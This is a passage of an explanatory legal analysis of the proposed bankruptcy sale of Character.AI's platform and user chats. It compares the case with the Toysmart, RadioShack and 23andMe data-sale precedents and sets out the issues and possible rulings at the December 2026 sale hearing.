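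For an individual user, the archive is probably a greater danger than the models. Anyone with access to the archive could search it by name, whereas extracting a particular person's secrets from a model would take luck and some idea of what to type. The under-18 exclusion therefore deals with the larger risk first, at least for the minors it covers. But European data protection authorities do not accept that a model is harmless just because its training data is gone. In a 2024 opinion, they concluded that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, which regulators have to judge case by case.

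The states want the sale to exclude every model that learned from minors' chats. That could also exclude the tool that keeps children out of adult chats, since software that recognizes teenagers from the way they write probably learned to do so from teenagers' conversations. Smirks and Pangs might then have to open in January without it. The judge could avoid this by limiting the exclusion to models that write the characters' replies, which would leave age-detection and safety models in the sale.

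## How earlier bankruptcy courts handled promises not to sell data

In 2015 Judge Shannon presided over the bankruptcy of RadioShack, an electronics chain that tried to sell its customer records after promising not to. That case, the earlier dispute over the toy seller Toysmart and the 2025 sale of the genetic-testing company 23andMe are the best guide to what he might do with Character.AI's chats. None of them binds him, and the parties negotiated most of the outcomes instead of having a judge decide who was right.

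### Toysmart (2000)

Toysmart.com sold toys online during the dot-com boom. Its privacy policy assured customers that their information "will never be shared with a third party", according to *Privacy for Sale* (2023) by Christopher Bradley, a law professor at the University of Kentucky. By the end of 1999 the company was spending nearly $200 to attract each customer, who spent only $44. When it failed in May 2000, its customer list was one of the few things it had gained from that spending, and it advertised the list for sale in newspapers. The list covered about 190,000 customers and included some information from or about children.

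The FTC sued to stop the sale as an unfair or deceptive practice and settled less than two weeks later. The settlement let Toysmart sell the data only to a "qualified buyer", which had to be in the same general line of business, buy the data along with core assets such as the name and website, and take over Toysmart's privacy promises. If the buyer later changed the policy, the change would apply to the data Toysmart had collected only for customers who opted in. The idea was that customers lose little privacy when a new owner runs the same business under the same privacy rules.

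Two of the five FTC commissioners dissented because Toysmart had promised never to share the data and the settlement let it do so without asking customers. The attorneys general of at least 44 states also objected, and wanted the sale limited to customers who opted in. The bankruptcy judge declined to rule until there was a buyer, and none came. "No one wanted to walk into a lawsuit," Toysmart's lawyer said. Toysmart had received a preliminary proposal of $100,000 for the data but decided it was not worth the cost of fighting the objectors. In January 2001 the court let a subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, pay $50,000 to have the records destroyed.

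The states therefore won by making the data too much trouble to buy, without a ruling that the promise prevented a sale. That tactic is less likely to work against Character.AI, because two bidders competed for the platform despite the states' objections.

Public anger over Toysmart also led Congress to pass the 2005 rule on selling customers' data, section 363(b)(1), and to create the consumer privacy ombudsman.

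### RadioShack (2015)

RadioShack promised in its privacy policy that it would not sell or rent customers' personal information "to anyone at any time". When it went bankrupt, it had records on more than 117 million people, including their names, addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and purchase histories. A coalition of 38 states, led by Texas, objected to the sale. Jessica Rich, director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, urged the ombudsman, Elise Frejka, in a letter to recommend the Toysmart conditions.

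The parties settled after mediation, and Shannon approved the settlement. General Wireless, an affiliate of the hedge fund Standard General, had already taken over many of the stores. It paid $26.2 million for the brand and some of the customer data. It got only seven of the roughly 170 types of data RadioShack had collected, and these did not include card numbers or phone numbers. It got email addresses only for customers who had asked about products in the previous two years. Customers could opt out, and RadioShack agreed to destroy most of the data it had not sold.

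This is the most useful precedent for the states, because the same judge approved a deal that gave the buyer little more than it needed to continue the business. A similar limit for Character.AI could exclude accounts whose owners had not logged in for two years.

But Shannon approved terms that both sides had already accepted, so the case does not show that he would impose them on an unwilling buyer. RadioShack's records were also easier to divide up than chats, because sensitive details can appear anywhere in a chat.

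General Wireless itself filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, less than two years after buying the records, which shows the risk of conditions that apply only to the first buyer.

### What ombudsmen usually recommend

The Toysmart settlement never took effect, but ombudsmen have used its terms ever since. To find out what they recommended, Bradley's team searched US bankruptcy dockets for mentions of a consumer privacy ombudsman or the law that creates the role. The team found 141 cases between 2005 and July 2020 in which an ombudsman had filed a written report, and recorded details such as the seller's industry, the sensitivity of the data and the conditions the ombudsman proposed.

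| What the reports recommended | Share of the 141 cases |
|---|---|
| A sale to a buyer that meets the usual Toysmart conditions | 84% |
| Expressly telling customers about the transfer | 68% |
| Some limit on later changes to the privacy policy | 48% |
| Customers' opt-in before such changes | 13% |

Ombudsmen recommended a sale with no restrictions in only one report, but they seldom tried to stop a sale, even when it broke a company's promise. They discussed state law in two-thirds of the reports, usually in only a few lines, and each time concluded that the sale would be lawful if the parties followed their recommendations.

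Judges rarely disagreed with the reports. Bradley found that nearly every sale either fell through or won approval with the ombudsman's recommendations in place. However, the reports suggested in only eight cases that the ombudsman's work had changed the deal. In many of the others, the parties had already arranged a sale that met the usual conditions, perhaps because they knew what an ombudsman would ask for. The count of eight therefore probably understates the system's effect.

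Bradley is harsher in a companion article, *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts* (2023), where he argues that the system mostly reassures the public and that companies in dozens of cases worked to avoid an ombudsman. He gives RadioShack as an example of the system working, but says that regulators and the press are rarely so active. They have been active over Character.AI, so its case is more like RadioShack's than the typical one in his sample.

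The sample otherwise has little in common with Character.AI. About 60% of the companies were retailers, and many of their ombudsmen reasoned that the worst a customer would suffer was unwanted mail. Selling chat histories could do users more harm than that. When data were more sensitive, ombudsmen tightened the conditions somewhat but still usually let the sale go ahead.

The ombudsmen were stricter about young children's data. In all four cases involving data covered by the federal law on children under 13, the ombudsman recommended destroying it. The ombudsman in the bankruptcy of the clothing chain Steve & Barry's wanted the company to presume that a customer of unknown age had been under 13 unless it reasonably believed otherwise. Character.AI asked users for a birth date, so it could claim such a belief for most accounts. But the states could use that ombudsman's report to argue that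 Character.AI should have to show which chats came from adults, and that it should destroy the youngest users' chats instead of just keeping them out of the sale.

Lucy Thomson, the ombudsman in the Character.AI case, is one of four people who handled nearly half of the cases in Bradley's study. If she follows the usual pattern, she will probably support a sale on the Toysmart conditions, with notice to users and a chance to opt out. Smirks and Pangs meets some of these conditions, since it is buying the whole platform and, according to the seller, will keep it running. However, its November contract lacked one of the most common conditions in the reports, a promise to follow Character.AI's privacy policy.

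Its ownership by an investment fund is less likely to be a problem, since several ombudsmen accepted private equity buyers. The ombudsman in the Steve & Barry's case was again stricter and did not think a buyer's "present intention" to continue the business was enough.

An opt-out might not change much in practice. In the four sales for which Bradley found figures, between 0.5% and 1.8% of the customers who received a notice opted out.

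### 23andMe (2025): the promise and the bidders

23andMe analyzed customers' saliva to tell them about their ancestry and health risks. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, after a 2023 data breach exposed information about roughly 7 million people. By the sale hearing, it had about 13 million customers, and its records included their DNA results, family trees and health survey answers.

23andMe's promises were less consistent than Toysmart's. Since 2007, the company had warned in every version of its main privacy statement that it might include personal information in a sale of the business. But in older versions it also said that it did not sell individual data "without explicit consent". Until December 2022, it also told Californians in a separate notice, partly in bold type, "we do not sell your Personal Information". Judge Brian Walsh set out this history in his *Memorandum Opinion*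 for the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri.

The bidding opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won the auction in May with a bid of $256 million, but Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, then offered $305 million through TTAM Research Institute, a new nonprofit that she funded and led. Regeneron did not raise its bid.

### What the states and the ombudsman said about 23andMe

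More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected at first to 23andMe's proposed sale. *The States’ Objection to the Debtors’ Proposed Sale of Customers’ Assets* (2025) did not oppose every sale, but said that 23andMe needed each customer's express, informed consent first. It argued that people have a basic right to control their own DNA, and that several states had passed laws requiring consent before a company transfers genetic data. It also cited assurances on the company's website, such as "Your privacy comes first."

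23andMe let customers delete their data, but the attorneys general did not think this was enough. They objected that customers might not know about the auction or their right to delete, and that a new owner could later take that right away. The same objections apply to Character.AI's delete button.

The ombudsman, Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, largely agreed with the states. His report ran to more than 200 pages. Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025), a law firm's critical summary, gives his main findings:

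- A typical customer was very unlikely to have understood that the privacy statement allowed a sale in bankruptcy.
- He could not conclude that the sale would comply with other laws unless customers consented.
- Without consent, the likely costs to customers outweighed the benefits.

Richards thought the genetic-privacy laws were the biggest legal obstacle. He was less worried about the states' general privacy laws, because they make exceptions for bankruptcies. Character Technologies can use his reasoning, since no law like the genetic-privacy laws specifically covers chats.

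He recommended that 23andMe get each customer's consent before transferring any data. His fallback, if the judge did not want to go that far, was to let the buyer take the data but not use a customer's information until that customer agreed. His weakest option was to notify every customer directly and remind them that they could delete their data.

Loeb & Loeb thought the report read like "a conclusion searching for supporting facts". The firm fairly complained that Richards did not address the main argument for the sale, which was that selling the business to a buyer who keeps its promises does not break them. But Richards was asking what customers had understood, and probably few of them thought about a sale of the company when they mailed in their saliva samples.

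### Why the judge approved the 23andMe sale

Walsh approved the sale on June 27, 2025. By then many states had settled or stopped actively opposing it, and only California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still contested it. His reasoning helps both sides in the Character.AI case.

Walsh's ruling on state law should help the states. He rejected 23andMe's argument that section 363(b)(1) lets a company ignore state restrictions on transferring data if its privacy policy allows a sale. He held that the section is an extra limit on what a bankrupt company may sell, so a company that satisfies it still has to obey other laws. Otherwise, he wrote, a company could escape those laws by publishing "a sufficiently loose privacy policy". If Shannon agrees, Character Technologies could be right about its "Business Transfers" clause and still lose because of a state privacy law.

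Walsh's holding on privacy policies should help Character Technologies. Richards wanted to count everything 23andMe had told customers about privacy, and to apply the policy in force when each customer signed up. Walsh held that only the formal policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing counts. He reasoned that the rule is mainly a quick way to decide whether a case needs an ombudsman, so Congress could not have wanted judges to study years of old web pages first. On this view, neither the chatbots' promises of confidentiality nor older versions of Character.AI's policy would count.

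He also gave little weight to the old statement in bold, because 23andMe had removed it before filing. The same reasoning would weaken the states' case if Character.AI had also removed its no-sale sentence before filing.

The company also benefits from his view that the duty to follow state law in 28 U.S.C. § 959(b) covers running a business but not selling one outside the ordinary course. The states could still cite his main ruling that state limits on transfers apply, but they would have to show that a particular law forbids this transfer.

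#### How 23andMe avoided the consent requirement

The five remaining states said that their genetic-privacy laws required separate consent from every customer. To avoid needing that consent, 23andMe restructured the deal so that it would first transfer the data to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh decided that the laws did not require consent for the transfer, because a company's own subsidiary is not an outsider, or for the sale, because the laws do not regulate who may own a testing company.

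The states complained that customers' DNA would end up with a new owner either way. The complaint was fair, and Walsh did not call it unreasonable. But he was convinced that 23andMe could achieve the same result through a reorganization plan, in which the data would never leave the company. That would have cost perhaps $20 million more and left customers without the extra privacy protections TTAM had offered.

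Smirks and Pangs is buying Character.AI's assets directly, as far as the public terms show. Walsh wrote that a direct sale would have raised the consent problem most clearly, so Character Technologies cannot rely on this part of his reasoning without changing its deal. It may not need that reasoning, given the exceptions in general privacy laws, but whether sensitive data requires consent remains unsettled.

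#### Why he did not require customers to opt in

Walsh rejected Richards's main recommendation because the sale would change little for customers, TTAM might refuse to close at the agreed price, and the company could fall back on a reorganization plan that did not require consent.

His first reason depended on who was buying. 23andMe's customers would deal with the same business, employees and privacy policy, led by one of the company's founders. TTAM had agreed to offer jobs to all the employees. Character.AI has already lost most of its staff and would pass to an outside investment fund. The states can reasonably argue that the St. Louis judge, who relied on continuity, would have found much less of it here.

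The second reason fits Character.AI better, because an opt-in rule could deter a buyer that wants the old accounts. The states can point to the backup bid from Immersive Holdings, though.

Walsh also relied on the notice customers had received. 23andMe had contacted current and former customers about the possible change of ownership, and it agreed with TTAM to email current customers again before closing. About 1.9 million people, roughly one in eight customers, deleted their accounts during the bankruptcy. That share is many times the opt-out rates Bradley found, though news coverage and public warnings probably explain much of the difference. Character Technologies chose not to email all its users, so they have had less opportunity than 23andMe's customers to decide for themselves.

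### The conditions and the appeal

TTAM agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policy and to let customers delete their data or leave its research program permanently. It also accepted limits on reselling the data, promised not to share personal information with insurers, and offered customers two years of identity-theft monitoring. *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections In Sale Of 23andMe* (2025), from the Missouri Attorney General's office, also lists checks that deletions had happened, a three-person privacy board, and reports to the state on request. The office said these terms resulted directly from the states' challenge. It had an obvious interest in taking credit, but the states were the main parties demanding such terms.

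Walsh did not impose the ombudsman's more ambitious ideas. Richards wanted TTAM to promise never to use data against a customer's best interests, but Walsh asked who would enforce that. He admitted that no court can make sure data stay safe after a sale closes. That is a good reason for the states to want chats left out of the Character.AI sale rather than sold with rules attached.

California asked the courts to pause the 23andMe sale while it appealed. Walsh refused on July 7 because the state had not shown that its residents would suffer irreparable harm, according to White and Williams' *23andMe Sale Update*. District Judge Matthew Schelp also refused three days later, and doubted that California had the right to appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*. The Eighth Circuit refused too, and the last temporary pause ended early on July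 12, according to *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*, by Paul, Weiss, the law firm that represented 23andMe. The sale closed two days later, and the data went to TTAM's new subsidiary.

Bloomberg Law's *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe’s Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025) reported that in August California dropped its appeal over the refusal to pause the sale. The judges in these appeals were deciding whether to delay the closing, so they made no final ruling on whether Walsh had read the genetic-privacy laws correctly. In May 2026 California sued over the 2023 data breach, which is a separate dispute.

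### Which precedents help each side

RadioShack is the most useful precedent for the states if they are willing to settle. Shannon has already approved its terms, and similar terms would let Smirks and Pangs run the platform without receiving everything users ever wrote. Toysmart supports the states' demand that any buyer accept the old privacy promises and get users to opt in before weakening them. The states can also cite the 23andMe ruling that a permissive privacy policy does not override state law.

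Precedent favors Character Technologies if it only wants permission to sell. Ombudsmen have approved most sales of customer data to a buyer continuing the business, and Walsh allowed one involving DNA data without asking customers to opt in. But those sales came with conditions that the company has not yet announced for adults' chats. The closer the terms Smirks and Pangs accepts are to TTAM's, the more the 23andMe ruling will help it.

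| | Toysmart | RadioShack | 23andMe | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Never to share data with a third party | Never to sell or rent personal information | Policy allowed transfer in a sale; older notices said "we do not sell" | Policy allows some disclosure in a sale; states also cite a statement that it does not sell data for money |
| Sensitivity | Shopping records | Purchases, contact details and card numbers | DNA, health and family information | Private conversations, some about health and self-harm |
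| Children's data | Some | Not a main issue | Not a main issue in the ruling | More than 2.1 million registered minors in the US |
| Buyer | None; a Disney subsidiary paid for destruction | Hedge fund affiliate already running many of the stores | Nonprofit led by the co-founder | New company owned by an investment fund |
| Conditions | Destruction of the data | Far less data, an opt-out and destruction of most of the rest | Existing policy, permanent deletion rights and limits on resale | Under-18 exclusion; no announced limits on using adults' chats; approval pending |

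## What the court must decide at the sale hearing

Faisal reported on December 6, 2026, that the platform sale and the Disney license still needed Judge Shannon's approval. Neither side had announced a settlement by then. The judge will consider the sale and the license on December 7 and 8, and if he approves them, the company expects the sale to close around December 31.

Before considering privacy, the judge must decide whether the sale is sensible. Courts usually defer to the debtor's business judgment, but they look more closely when a company sells nearly everything it owns. *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, the 2025 ruling in which the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri let 23andMe sell its customers' DNA data, lists the usual tests: a sound business reason, reasonable notice, a fair price, and no unfair benefit to insiders or the buyer. Character Technologies should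 do well on price, because two bidders competed for the platform, and on business reason, because it is losing money and has hardly any staff. It is weaker on notice, because it relied on its blog and app to tell users about the case.

### Whether the privacy policy prohibited the transfer

The Bankruptcy Code's privacy rule restricts the sale only if the company's privacy policy on October 12 prohibited the transfer of personally identifiable information to outsiders. The company wins on this point if the no-sale sentence the states quoted was no longer in the policy on that date, or if the judge treats the "Business Transfers" clause as an exception to it. The states win if the sentence was still there and the judge finds the clause's permission to disclose "certain information" too vague to cover years of conversations.

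The company is more likely to win, though its policy is less favorable to it than 23andMe's was. 23andMe had told customers that their data might be "accessed, sold or transferred" in a bankruptcy or a sale of assets, and that its privacy statement would still apply to the buyer. Character.AI's clause uses the vaguer word "disclose". But a sale of assets in bankruptcy is still a sale of assets, so the clause does not need to mention bankruptcy if Shannon follows Walsh, who thought that 23andMe had changed nothing important when it added the word in 2022.

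Shannon could rule that the sale is lawful even if the states are right that the policy prohibited the transfer. In that case, the Code requires an ombudsman, notice and a hearing, and the US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman 19 days before this hearing. Shannon would then not have to choose between the two readings, which would make his decision harder to overturn. He would still have to consider the circumstances of the sale and the other laws the states cite.

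Walsh noted that the Code does not make clear whether the extra conditions apply when a court appoints an ombudsman it was not required to appoint. But he found it hard to imagine approving a disputed sale of personal data without weighing the circumstances. If Shannon agrees, he might weigh them even if the company wins the argument about its policy, so winning it would not help the company much.

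### Whether chats are personally identifiable information

The sale includes names and email addresses, which are on the Code's list, so the privacy rule could apply to the sale whether or not the list covers chats. It is harder to decide whether the rule protects the chats themselves.

A chat counts as personally identifiable information only if disclosing it would result in someone contacting or identifying the user who wrote it. The company could argue that a chat with a pirate character about a shipwreck wouldn't identify the user. The states can answer that each chat is linked to a user's profile, so the buyer would know who wrote it.

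The states have the better argument as long as the link remains. Walsh considered a similar question in 23andMe's case and wrote that the company's electronic records, which included DNA results as well as names and email addresses, "certainly" qualified. But nobody seems to have disputed this, and he did not go through the definition item by item.

The company could weaken the argument by offering to transfer old chats without names, email addresses or account numbers. Many of the chats might then fall outside the definition, even though a reader could still work out who wrote some of them. But the company says it is transferring the chats so that users can keep access to them, and the buyer could not provide that access without a way to match chats to accounts. That would make it hard for the company to claim that the chats are anonymous.

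### Whether anyone has shown that the sale would break another law

This is the states' best chance of changing the deal. Shannon does not have to follow the 23andMe ruling, which Walsh issued in Missouri, but does have to follow the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. Walsh relied partly on a 1997 Third Circuit decision, *Integrated Solutions*, which refused to let a bankruptcy sale override a state's limits on transferring certain legal claims. The company would struggle to persuade Shannon that state limits on transferring data are different.

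The states still have to identify a law that this sale would break. Their most promising candidate is the consent requirement for sensitive data in many states' privacy laws. To use it, a state would have to show that its law covers Character Technologies, that the chats contain sensitive data, and that users' original consent did not extend to a new owner.

The company's risk scores would make it harder to believe a claim that it cannot tell which chats contain such data. If it flagged users for messages about self-harm, for example, it already has a list of some of the accounts most likely to contain health information.

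A successful argument under one state's law might block only part of the sale. If Colorado proved that its residents had to consent, the judge could exclude their sensitive chats and approve the sale of the rest. But the company might find it simpler to apply the strictest state's rule to all Americans than to sort the archive by state, especially since people move.

The states fail at this step if they raise only general doubts. Walsh approved the 23andMe sale even though the ombudsman was uncertain about state law, so the states would probably need more than a report in which Thomson is similarly uncertain.

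A violation could also reduce what creditors receive. California argued in the 23andMe case that it could seek a penalty for each transfer of genetic data without consent, and that these penalties might use up much of the sale money. Walsh dismissed that argument only because he had found no violation. If Shannon found one in this case, the company would have trouble defending the sale as a sound business decision.

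### Which objections the states can still raise

The states filed their main objection at least two days after the November 18 deadline, so the company could ask the judge to disregard it.

The judge probably won't reject the states' filing for being late, because they had so little time with the contract and the bankruptcy rules let a judge accept a late filing when there is a good excuse. He also seems to have taken at least one of their complaints seriously. Dupré reported that he made the company name the bidder's backer, though he might have required this without the states.

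Refusing to hear the 42 attorneys general over a delay of a few days would also be risky for Shannon, because it would give them a good argument on appeal. In the 23andMe case, Walsh rejected Texas's complaint that it had received too little notice, partly because objectors had more than three weeks to respond after the auction. They could also file more objections when bidding reopened. Here, the main deadline fell 13 days before the auction, and the company announced the result five days before the hearing.

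Even without the November filing, the states could object to changes in the Smirks and Pangs agreement under the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. The price has changed. The under-18 exclusion is also apparently new, so the states could argue that it is too narrow because it doesn't cover chats that adult users had as children.

The states can't use this route to object to the use of adults' chats if neither the November contract nor the final one restricts it, because nothing would have changed. The notice also protects the choice of Smirks and Pangs, but not of Immersive Holdings, so if Immersive became the buyer, the states could question both its identity and its ability to perform.

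### What each ruling would mean for the chats

| Ruling | Adults' accounts and chats | Under-18 accounts and chats |
|---|---|---|
| Approval as proposed | Go to Smirks and Pangs at closing, with no announced limits on their use | Stay with Character Technologies |
| Approval with conditions | Go to the buyer under rules in the court's order, such as a ban on resale | Stay, possibly with rules for storing or deleting them |
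| Exclusion of more data | Only some go, for example those of recent users | Stay, along with any childhood chats removed from adults' accounts |
| Postponement | Stay for now | Stay for now |
| Rejection | Stay until another sale or a shutdown | Stay until a later sale, a shutdown or deletion |

Approval with conditions seems the most likely result, because ombudsmen usually recommend it and Shannon approved similar terms for RadioShack. It is less clear what conditions Shannon can impose if the buyer objects. Walsh assumed he had the power to require customers' consent but did not rule on whether he did. He did write that a debtor's refusal to consider privacy could at some stage show poor business judgment, which would be a reason to refuse the sale until the terms improved. A judge can often get the terms he wants by saying which order he would sign and letting the lawyers redraft it.

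An obvious condition of approval would be an email to every user with an address on file, sent early enough for them to delete their accounts before the sale closes. If the court approves the sale on December 8, there would be 23 days to do this before the planned closing. There is precedent for a shorter period, since 23andMe agreed to email its current customers at least two days before closing, but two days is too little for someone who has lost their password.

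Walsh also had a reason, absent here, to approve the sale. 23andMe's main creditors were customers affected by its data breach, so much of the money from selling the business, including their data, would go to them. Character Technologies told the court that its users are not creditors. Families with claims against the company might benefit from a higher price, but most people whose chats are for sale would get nothing.

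#### Postponement

North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, said on November 30 that the states wanted the court to block the sale of children's data "while we work through the legal steps necessary to protect this data", according to Bot Mutiny. His office also said Thomson would file reports before the company sold any assets. If she has not finished them by the hearing, the judge has a straightforward reason to wait.

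A two-week delay would cost about $4 million if the company were still losing the $8 million to $9 million a month it lost before the bankruptcy. That is almost twice the gap between the two cash bids for the platform, but the real cost is probably lower now that most of the staff work for Disney. A longer delay would go past the contract's December 31 closing deadline, which the company and the buyer could agree to extend.

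The judge could also approve the Disney license in December and decide on the platform later. Disney is not buying chats, so this would bring in some money without settling what happens to them.

#### Rejection, the backup bidder and a shutdown

If Smirks and Pangs drops out, Immersive Holdings is entitled to buy the platform. A sale to Immersive would solve a problem specific to Smirks and Pangs, such as doubts about its owners, but it would not solve a problem with the chats unless Immersive accepted stricter terms.

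Immersive might need a separate hearing. When Walsh approved 23andMe's sale to the nonprofit TTAM, he left objections to the backup bidder, Regeneron, for later because they might never matter. Shannon could do the same with objections to Immersive, but the company would then have to keep the platform running with very few employees during a second dispute.

The company's October warning that it might have to shut the platform down is less convincing now that it has two serious bidders. The judge could test the warning by asking both bidders' lawyers at the hearing whether their clients would still buy under the privacy conditions he is considering.

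If both refused, the case might move to Chapter 7, in which a trustee takes over the company and sells what is left. Active users would probably lose their characters. The privacy rule would still apply, since it limits what a "trustee" may sell. Anyone who wanted to buy only the archive would face the same questions with a weaker case, because a buyer that did not run the service could hardly claim to need the chats to run it.

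### The 14-day stay and appeals

An order approving a bankruptcy sale normally takes effect after 14 days, to give objectors time to appeal. The judge can shorten or waive this delay. Walsh cut it to 10 days for 23andMe, which was losing money daily. Character Technologies may not need a waiver, because the delay on an order signed on December 8 would end on December 22. Even an order signed on December 16 would allow a closing on December 31.

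Objectors generally have the same 14 days to appeal, but filing an appeal does not stop the closing. They would have to ask first Shannon and then the federal district court in Delaware for a longer pause, called a stay pending appeal. They would need to show that they are likely to win and that closing the sale would cause harm no court could later repair.

California failed to get such a pause in the 23andMe case. The states would have a somewhat better argument about harm here, because the chats would go to a new owner with largely new staff, and nobody can make an employee forget a conversation they have read. The company would reply that users can still delete their accounts.

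The states might not be allowed to appeal. The bankruptcy rules bar an attorney general who appears on behalf of consumer creditors from appealing. Walsh thought it unclear whether this rule stopped the states in his case, and the district judge in that case said California had failed to show that the sale harmed it, according to Bloomberg Law. It helps Kentucky and Pennsylvania that they are listed among Character Technologies' largest creditors, but a creditor usually has to show that a ruling hurts its own interests, and a sale that raises money for creditors does not obviously do that. The US Trustee would have a stronger right to appeal because the Code lets it raise any issue in a bankruptcy case, but it has not said that it would appeal.

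#### Protection for a good-faith buyer

Under section 363(m) of the Code, if nobody obtains a stay before the sale closes, a later reversal does not affect the validity of a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith. The days before closing are therefore especially important to anyone who wants to appeal. The rule is meant to let people buy from bankrupt companies without worrying that an appeals court will take the assets back a year later.

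The rule does not forbid appeals, so objectors can continue their challenge after the sale closes. *23andMe's Ch. 11 Sale Flouted State Privacy Law, Calif. Says* (Geoghegan, 2025) reported that California was still asking a federal judge to undo the 23andMe sale in September 2025, two months after it closed. Objectors to the Character.AI sale might be more likely to succeed on issues that do not threaten the sale, such as how the company stores the minors' chats it keeps.

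The buyer gets this protection only if it acted in good faith and paid value. The Third Circuit has required judges to examine good faith before approving a sale since its 1986 decision in *Abbotts Dairies*, where it was concerned that a buyer had offered the bankrupt company's chief executive a lucrative job. The states' complaint about the job promised to Character.AI's top lawyer therefore bears on good faith, though the competitive auction is good evidence against collusion.

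### What the states could do after closing

If the sale closes, the states can still sue Smirks and Pangs over its own conduct. For example, if it trained a model on a 2023 chat in 2027 without the consent state law required, the violation would have occurred in 2027.

The line is easier to draw for new conduct than for data collected before the sale. A defense lawyer might argue that the buyer's protection from claims over earlier "user interactions" also covers later uses of the same conversations. The states could prevent this by asking the court to add a sentence, common in large bankruptcy sales, saying that nothing in the order limits a government's power to regulate the new owner after closing. Adding it would cost creditors little, since a buyer that intends to obey the law has no good reason to refuse.

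Individual users might also be able to sue despite the order if they never received proper notice. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York let some drivers pursue claims against the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches, even though the new company had bought the old one's assets free and clear. The old company had known, or should have known, about the defect and had not notified the drivers directly. That decision does not bind a Delaware judge, and Character.AI's users would have to show that their situation is similar. But it gives Smirks and Pangs its own reason to want every user emailed before closing, because a blog post may not be enough to protect it.
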